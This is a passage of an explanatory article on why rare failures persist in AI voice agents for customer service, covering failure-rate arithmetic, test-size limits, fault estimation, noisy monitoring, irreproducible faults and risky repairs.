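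The poll measures annoyance, not how often bots misunderstand people. A respondent might have chosen that answer because of one terrible call, a typed chatbot or an old phone menu. More than half of respondents had tried to get round a bot, and 43.9% of those, or more than a fifth of everyone polled, had shouted "human" or "person" on the phone.

Parloa, which commissioned the poll, sells AI agents for customer service, and complaints about bots help it argue that businesses need better ones. In the same poll, 85% said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. A system could meet that standard on average and still fail the same stroke patient on all five calls.

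Independent surveys give some context, but their questions differ. Tangermann also cites a Pew Research poll in which only 16% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on society, but that could reflect worries about jobs as much as bad phone calls. The German interview study by Wuttke and colleagues is more relevant because its interviewees had just used a voice agent, though they were answering a researcher's questions, not seeking help from a company.

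## Why rare failures persist as the technology improves

In Parloa's poll, most Americans said they would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. An agent that failed on one call in 1,000 would have a hundredth of that failure rate, but at a company that takes a million calls a day, it would still fail 1,000 times daily.

### Volume

The number of failures is the number of calls multiplied by the failure rate, so growth can cancel out an improvement. If a company with 1,000 failures a day cuts its agent's failure rate by 90% but then gives it ten times as many calls, it will still have 1,000 failures a day. Each caller is at less risk, but journalists and watchdogs may hear of as many bad calls as before.

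High call volume doesn't make failures inevitable. At one failure per billion calls, a company handling a million calls a day would average almost three years between failures. Growth in call volume keeps rare failures visible, but it doesn't explain why the failure rate stays above zero.

### Errors over a long call

If an agent handles 99.5% of turns correctly and its errors are independent, about 9.5% of 20-turn calls will contain at least one error (1 − 0.995²⁰). To reduce that to one call in 1,000, the agent could make only one error in about 20,000 turns.

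Errors on real calls are rarely independent, because a bad line or an unfamiliar accent affects the whole call. If the agent makes an error on 10% of turns with one caller in 20 and none with anyone else, its average is still 0.5% per turn, but only 4.4% of 20-turn calls contain an error. At that average, at most 10% of these calls could contain an error, however the errors were distributed, so independent errors are close to the worst case.

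There is some evidence of this clustering. Of Ray and Barres's three-field calls, 53% were fully correct, compared with the 42% expected if errors were independent and accuracy per value were the same. Clustering raises the overall share of error-free calls but concentrates errors on some callers. In the invented example, 88% of those callers' calls contain an error.

An error also does no lasting harm if somebody corrects it. If the agent and caller together corrected 80% of errors, only about 2% of the 20-turn calls in the independent case would end with an uncorrected error. Compounding therefore makes high reliability harder to reach, but it doesn't put a permanent lower limit on the failure rate. Halving the error rate per turn roughly halves the share of calls affected.

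### How many clean calls prove a low failure rate

A company has to make many test calls to measure a rare failure rate before launch. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* calls without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. After *n* clean calls, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean calls. If one call fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

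Each agent in the bank and utility tests made 300 calls. Even a perfect score would have shown only that its failure rate on that mix of calls was below about 1%.

Simulated callers can make 30,000 calls fairly quickly because many can run at once, but judging the calls is harder. At three minutes a call, one person would need about 40 working weeks to listen to them all. An automated grader is faster, but if it missed half the failures, finding none in 30,000 calls would show only that the failure rate was below two in 10,000.

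The limit is also an average across all callers. If 1% of the test calls come from people with impaired speech, there are only 300 such calls, and the limit for that group is 1%, a hundred times higher than the overall limit.

Updates also make it harder to collect enough calls on a single version of the system. A surgery that takes 7,500 calls a month would need four months to collect 30,000. If its supplier replaced the speech recogniser in the third month, the earlier calls would provide little evidence of how the new version performs.

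In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made a more extreme version of this argument about software on which lives depend. If an aircraft system must fail less than once in a billion hours, nobody can demonstrate that reliability by running the system and waiting, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Voice agents don't need to be nearly so reliable, but the amount of testing still limits what a company can prove about its agent, which may well be more reliable than anyone can show.

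### Forecasting from small tests

A test would yield more information if it measured how close each clean call came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to do this for models that answer in text. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that usually gets a safe answer may occasionally get a harmful one. The researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a small test. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set would be to get a harmful answer.

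The prediction uses a pattern in extreme values. If *p* is the probability that the worst request gets a harmful answer, each tenfold increase in the number of requests tends to multiply −ln *p* by the same factor.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests goes wrong once in 100,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 goes wrong once in 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a factor of 0.6, from 11.5 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases in the number of requests, at the same factor, bring it to 4.1 and then 2.5. The worst of 10,000 requests would then go wrong about 1.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 8%. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures.

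Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large.

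The method would take more work for phone calls, because testers would have to run the same call many times to estimate the chance that the whole call goes wrong. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, without generating thousands of answers. The method also assumes that test requests and live requests come from the same population. A forecast based on callers with American accents could be badly wrong for callers with Scottish accents.

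### Many rare causes

Even when testing reveals a rare failure, fixing its cause may barely reduce the total number of failures. In an analysis of faults in IBM's software published in 1984, Edward Adams of IBM found that about a third would each cause a failure, on average, only once in about 5,000 years of running.

A voice agent could have a similar collection of faults. If it had 1,000 faults that each spoiled one call in a million, together they would spoil one call in 1,000. Fixing ten of them would reduce the failure rate by only 1%.

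Engineers can use Good–Turing estimation to estimate how often software will fail because of faults they haven't seen yet. The method dates from Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to reports from people who try software before its release.

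The calculation is the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If many kinds have appeared only once, many more probably haven't appeared at all.

Suppose Fiona Marsh's surgery has handled 10,000 calls, of which 200 failed, and 30 kinds of failure occurred only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15%. The chance that the next call will fail in a new way is about 30/10,000, or 0.3%. If the surgery's supplier fixed every kind of failure seen so far without causing others, the failure rate would fall from 2% to about 0.3%, and all the remaining failures would be of kinds nobody at the surgery had seen.

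The estimate that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound is one only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, it was at or above the true value in just 57% of samples. A company that wants a safe limit should therefore add a margin. The estimate also applies to the mix of callers who produced the data, so a figure from simulated calls is a poor guide to live calls with a different mix.

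A known fault can hide others. Callers who can't get past the identity check never reach the booking stage, so any faults they would have encountered there stay hidden. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their estimate doesn't need to count these faults separately, because nobody can encounter them in the current version. But once the supplier repairs the identity check, more callers will reach the booking stage, and the surgery will need a new estimate.

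New causes of failure keep appearing, for instance when doctors start prescribing a new medicine or a supplier updates its software. Without them, the share of faults not yet seen would shrink towards zero as calls accumulated. How low the failure rate can go therefore depends on whether engineers find and fix faults faster than new ones appear.

### Alarms that are mostly false

Companies can also monitor live calls for failures, but the rarer the failures are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. The table shows this effect over a million calls, using a monitor that correctly classifies 99% of good calls and 99% of bad ones.

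| Failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The monitor is equally accurate in all three rows. As the agent improves, failures become rarer, but the monitor still wrongly flags about as many good calls. At one failure in 1,000 calls, staff would have to review about 11 flagged calls to find each real failure, and they might reasonably stop reviewing them.

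A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. At one failure in 1,000, the first monitor flags 10,980 calls, of which 990 are real failures. A second monitor with the same accuracy and independent errors would keep 980 of those failures and only about 100 of the false alarms, so 91% of the calls still flagged would be real failures. But two language models that read the same faulty transcript would not make independent errors, because both would probably miss a misheard name.

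Software can check for some failures much more reliably. If the agent says "You're booked in for Friday", software can look for the booking in the diary. It only has to recognise the claim, and it catches a failure that callers often mistake for success. The same check can't detect that the agent booked an appointment for the wrong patient. The difficulty of detecting failures therefore slows progress most where a company has no independent record of what the caller wanted.

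### Failures that don't recur

An engineer who finds a failed call will usually replay it to look for the cause. The second attempt may go perfectly, because a language model can choose different words each time and a small network delay can change who speaks first. Ray and Barres saw many tasks change outcome when they repeated them.

If a fault appears in 2% of identical calls, 20 replays have a 67% chance of missing it. An engineer would need about 150 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and another 150 without the fault to be reasonably sure that a repair had worked.

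Some failures have causes outside the call. *Why Voice AI Still Breaks at Scale* (Sharma, 2025) describes an agent that slowed down every Tuesday at 3 p.m. Replaying a slow call on another day would not have reproduced the delay. After two weeks, engineers traced it to their speech synthesis supplier, which updated its model at that time each week without telling them.

Faults that do recur can be much easier to diagnose. *Building Voice AI* (Hutchison, 2026) describes a home-made assistant that kept interrupting itself when its developer demonstrated it on a phone's loudspeaker. Hutchison reproduced the problem. In the log, the first two answers had stopped after about 25 milliseconds, although nobody had spoken. The cause was probably echo, with the microphone picking up the assistant's own voice.

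Failures that don't recur can be repaired, but slowly. Good records reduce the number of replays an engineer needs. A company that keeps the audio, the timing of each step and the version of every component can often find the cause from the original call, while a company that keeps only a transcript may never find it.

### Repairs that cause new failures

Fixing one failure can also make other calls worse. The voice detector that stopped Whisper from inventing text during silence also removed much of what whispering speakers said. A longer wait before replying reduces interruptions but delays every answer.

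Changes to an agent's written instructions have similar side effects. In *PRISM*, a language model at first rewrote the whole set of instructions whenever a test failed. The new version often passed the failed tests but failed others that the old one had passed, so the agent went back and forth without improving. Progress was steadier when the model changed only the part responsible, usually 20 to 50 lines at a time.

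Complicated agents were harder to repair. All the agents with fewer than 30 tests eventually passed every test, after about four rounds of changes on average. Of the agents with more than 60 tests, 89% did so, after about 21 rounds. A repair has more chances to break something when there are more tests, but a larger set also detects damage that a smaller one would miss.

Repairing a very rare fault may not be worth the risk. Suppose a fault spoils one call in 100,000, and a repair has a 2% chance of introducing a new fault that spoils one call in 1,000. On average, the repair prevents one failure per 100,000 calls and causes two. Adams similarly concluded that installing corrections to IBM's software could do more harm than good when a customer was unlikely to encounter the faults they fixed.

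More repairs are worthwhile if the company can find the faults they introduce quickly. It could send 1% of its calls to the repaired version at first and compare the results before switching the rest. A new fault that spoils one call in 1,000 would show up after a few thousand calls, provided someone recognises the failures, but the rarest faults will still get through.

### Harder calls for better agents

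Companies tend to give voice agents more difficult work as the agents improve. PolyAI's *Toward the agentic enterprise* describes Meg, a voice agent at the casino company Mohegan Sun, which began by answering common questions and gradually took on event registrations and hotel bookings. Google has expanded the range of errands Duplex handles in the same way.

Giving an improved agent harder calls can raise its overall failure rate, even if it has become more reliable at every task. For example, an agent that fails on 1% of simple calls and 10% of complicated ones would fail on 10 calls a week if a company gave it 1,000 simple calls. If a new version halved both rates and the company replaced half the simple calls with complicated ones, the agent would fail on about 28 calls a week, 25 of them complicated.

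Giving complicated calls to voice agents may still benefit customers if those calls previously meant a long wait for a person who also made mistakes. But McKinsey warns that companies too often give voice agents jobs they can't do, partly because managers start by asking how many calls they can keep away from staff. A company can always leave the difficult calls to people, so this cause of failure comes from a business decision rather than a technical limit.

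### Are the failures engineering faults?

Sharma argues that the models are now good enough and that the cause of failures in live service is "almost never the models". The parts of a typical voice agent often come from five different companies. Any part can fail or change without warning, and there may be nobody responsible for the whole system.

Two of Sharma's examples concern staff more than software. A healthcare company launched a scheduling agent without telling its call centre, whose employees spent two weeks correcting the agent's mistakes by hand while its success rate looked excellent. At a financial company, three teams each assumed that another was monitoring the agent, and they blamed the model for three months before anyone asked who was supposed to handle errors.

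*PRISM* likewise concludes that language models are capable enough and that companies lack good methods for writing and testing instructions. Both arguments come from people with a commercial interest. Sharma runs Hamming, which tests and monitors voice agents, and *PRISM* comes from staff at Yellow.ai, which runs business agents. They may still be right, and the speech synthesiser crashes in the bank test support part of Sharma's argument.

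The claim that models "almost never" cause failures is hard to reconcile with the simulated tests. Newer models more than doubled the best score on Ray and colleagues' realistic calls, which could not have happened if models had caused hardly any of the earlier failures. Reviewers also found that most of the agents' errors they examined in that test were mistakes in reasoning or transcription.

Sharma and the testers disagree partly because they look at different calls. In simulations, tools respond instantly and nobody forgets to tell the call centre, so these tests leave out many of the faults Sharma describes. Companies will also have removed some of the obvious model errors before launching an agent. The improvement in test scores mostly concerns common failures, and rare ones may have different causes.

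Other developers still see important weaknesses in the models. Luka Chkhetiani, who develops speech models, told the Convo AI World Podcast that reliability is "the biggest thing right now", because very good models break easily in certain conditions. According to Begeek's *L’IA vocale face au défi des conversations vraiment naturelles* (2026), Shawn Wen, chief technology officer of the voice agent company PolyAI, said at the HumanX conference in September 2026 that speech recognisers still miss decisive words, and that models need to reason faster for a conversation to feel natural.

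Wen's remarks have appeared in several languages, and some of their meaning could have changed in translation. Сизов (2026), in *Експерти вважають, що голосовий ШІ ще не досяг свого зіркового моменту ChatGPT*, gives longer quotations in Ukrainian, probably translated from a TechCrunch article. In both versions, Wen says that voice AI hasn't yet had its "ChatGPT moment" and describes faster reasoning as the next challenge, but doesn't say that the problem is unsolvable.

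PolyAI is trying to solve part of the problem. Two months before the conference, it released a model that takes in the caller's audio directly, without a separate recogniser, according to SiliconANGLE's *PolyAI launches new real-time voice conversation model* (2026). OpenAI removed another source of error when it dropped the separate turn detector from GPT-Live, though timing problems still appeared in the freight tests.

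The two sides therefore disagree more about where to look for failures than about whether they can be fixed. A weakness in a model can be fixed too. For example, extra training on British voices made one speech recogniser more accurate on bank queries. To find out which causes matter most, researchers would need a random sample of failed live calls, with recordings and records of every tool call. Companies have this data, but the published breakdowns of causes come from simulated calls and typed conversations.

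### Errors that better technology can't remove

Some errors would remain even if every component worked perfectly, because the agent doesn't have the information it needs. A surname can come through a phone line too unclearly for anyone to be sure of it, and some names sound identical even on a clear line. Stephenson of Deepgram, which sells speech recognition, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that "there really isn't a zero percent word error rate", even with humans.

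A better recogniser can't recover a sound that the phone line has removed. In the earlier example of Fiona's blurred surname, the most likely reading, "Marks", had a probability of only 45%. If the sound allows no better estimate, the best guess is wrong 55% of the time.

Timing has the same kind of limit. When Fiona pauses after "Thursday", she may not yet have decided to change the day to Friday, so the agent has no correction to detect. Any agent that replies promptly will therefore sometimes reply too soon, as people do.

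These limits apply to the agent's first guess, and the call can still succeed if that guess is wrong. If the surgery has only one patient with Fiona's date of birth and a surname that fits the sound, the agent can find her record without hearing the last consonant. Otherwise it can ask her to spell the name or type her date of birth on the keypad. If it replies too soon after "Thursday", it can stop, listen to the correction and look for a slot on Friday.

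Each further check removes some of the remaining errors but takes more of the caller's time. If each one caught 90% of the remaining errors, two checks would reduce 100 errors to one. In practice checks can do much worse, and many errors got through even the fixed procedure in Ray and Barres's test. One quick read-back is probably enough for a haircut booking, but a surgery taking the name of a medicine might want the agent to compare the answer with the patient's prescriptions and have a member of staff listen to the recording if nothing matches.
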